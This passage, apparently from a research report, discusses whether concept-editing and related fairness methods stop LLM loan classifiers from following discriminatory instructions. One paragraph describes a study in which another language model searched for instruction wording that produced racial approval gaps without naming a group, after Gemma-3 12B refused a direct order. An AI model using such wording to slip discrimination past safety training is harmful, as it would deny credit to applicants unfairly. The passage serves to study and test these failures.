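If affine concept editing hid an applicant's sex completely, a model told to approve only men would have to treat the male and female versions of an application alike, perhaps by refusing both. The edit would also act on the word "men" in the instruction, which might weaken the instruction or just make it confusing. But an application that states "sex | male" gives the model a clearer signal than a name does, and stating race was one of the changes that could make Nguyen and Tan's method fail.

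Simple edits can also leave a trace of the original group. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three existing ways of pushing Llama-2-7B's activations from one gender towards the other. Newly trained classifiers could recover the original gender 78% of the time before the edits and 89% to 99% after them. Affine concept editing may leave a similar trace, but the paper's result doesn't test this directly, because the three edits aimed at the other gender and affine concept editing aims at a midpoint.

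The closest evidence on explicit wording comes from image generators. When a prompt specified a gender, the subspace method cut one generator's rate of producing the wrong one from 2.4% to 0.8%, so the generator still followed explicit wording. But *EquiSteer* (2026) found that erasing gender made images match such prompts less well, and fixed this with a gate that preserves gender when the prompt specifies it. That suits an illustrator who asks for a female doctor, but in a loan classifier the same gate could allow an instruction like "approve only men" to take effect.

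The model's ordinary safety training may stop the crudest instructions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Gemma-3 12B refused a direct order to deny mortgages to Black applicants. The researchers then had another language model search for instructions that would produce a racial gap without asking for one. In four runs, it found wording that named no racial group but produced gaps of 2 to 28 percentage points on new applications, compared with about 0.1 points under the standard prompt. This study is closer than the other lending studies to the missing test of a written credit policy, because it varied the instructions and compared applications that differed only in the name. But the search was looking for harmful wording, so its results show that such gaps are possible but can't be used to estimate the effect of a typical policy.

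A fairness reward model would probably give a low score to reasoning such as "the policy covers only men, and she is a woman". That would not help her if the model reasoned this way in all 32 attempts, because the method can only choose among the model's answers. Separate cut-offs have a similar weakness. If the instruction pushes every woman's score close to zero, the lender can lower the cut-off for women until enough of them pass, but the scores may no longer show which of them would repay.

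A researcher with an open model could test the midpoint method properly by running the neutral policy and the one that says "men usually repay" on the same matched applications, with and without the edit. If the sentence widened the gap by 9 points in the original model and by 1 point in the edited one, the edit would be blocking a stated criterion as well as the model's own associations. The researcher would also have to check that the edited model still approved the applicants who went on to repay.
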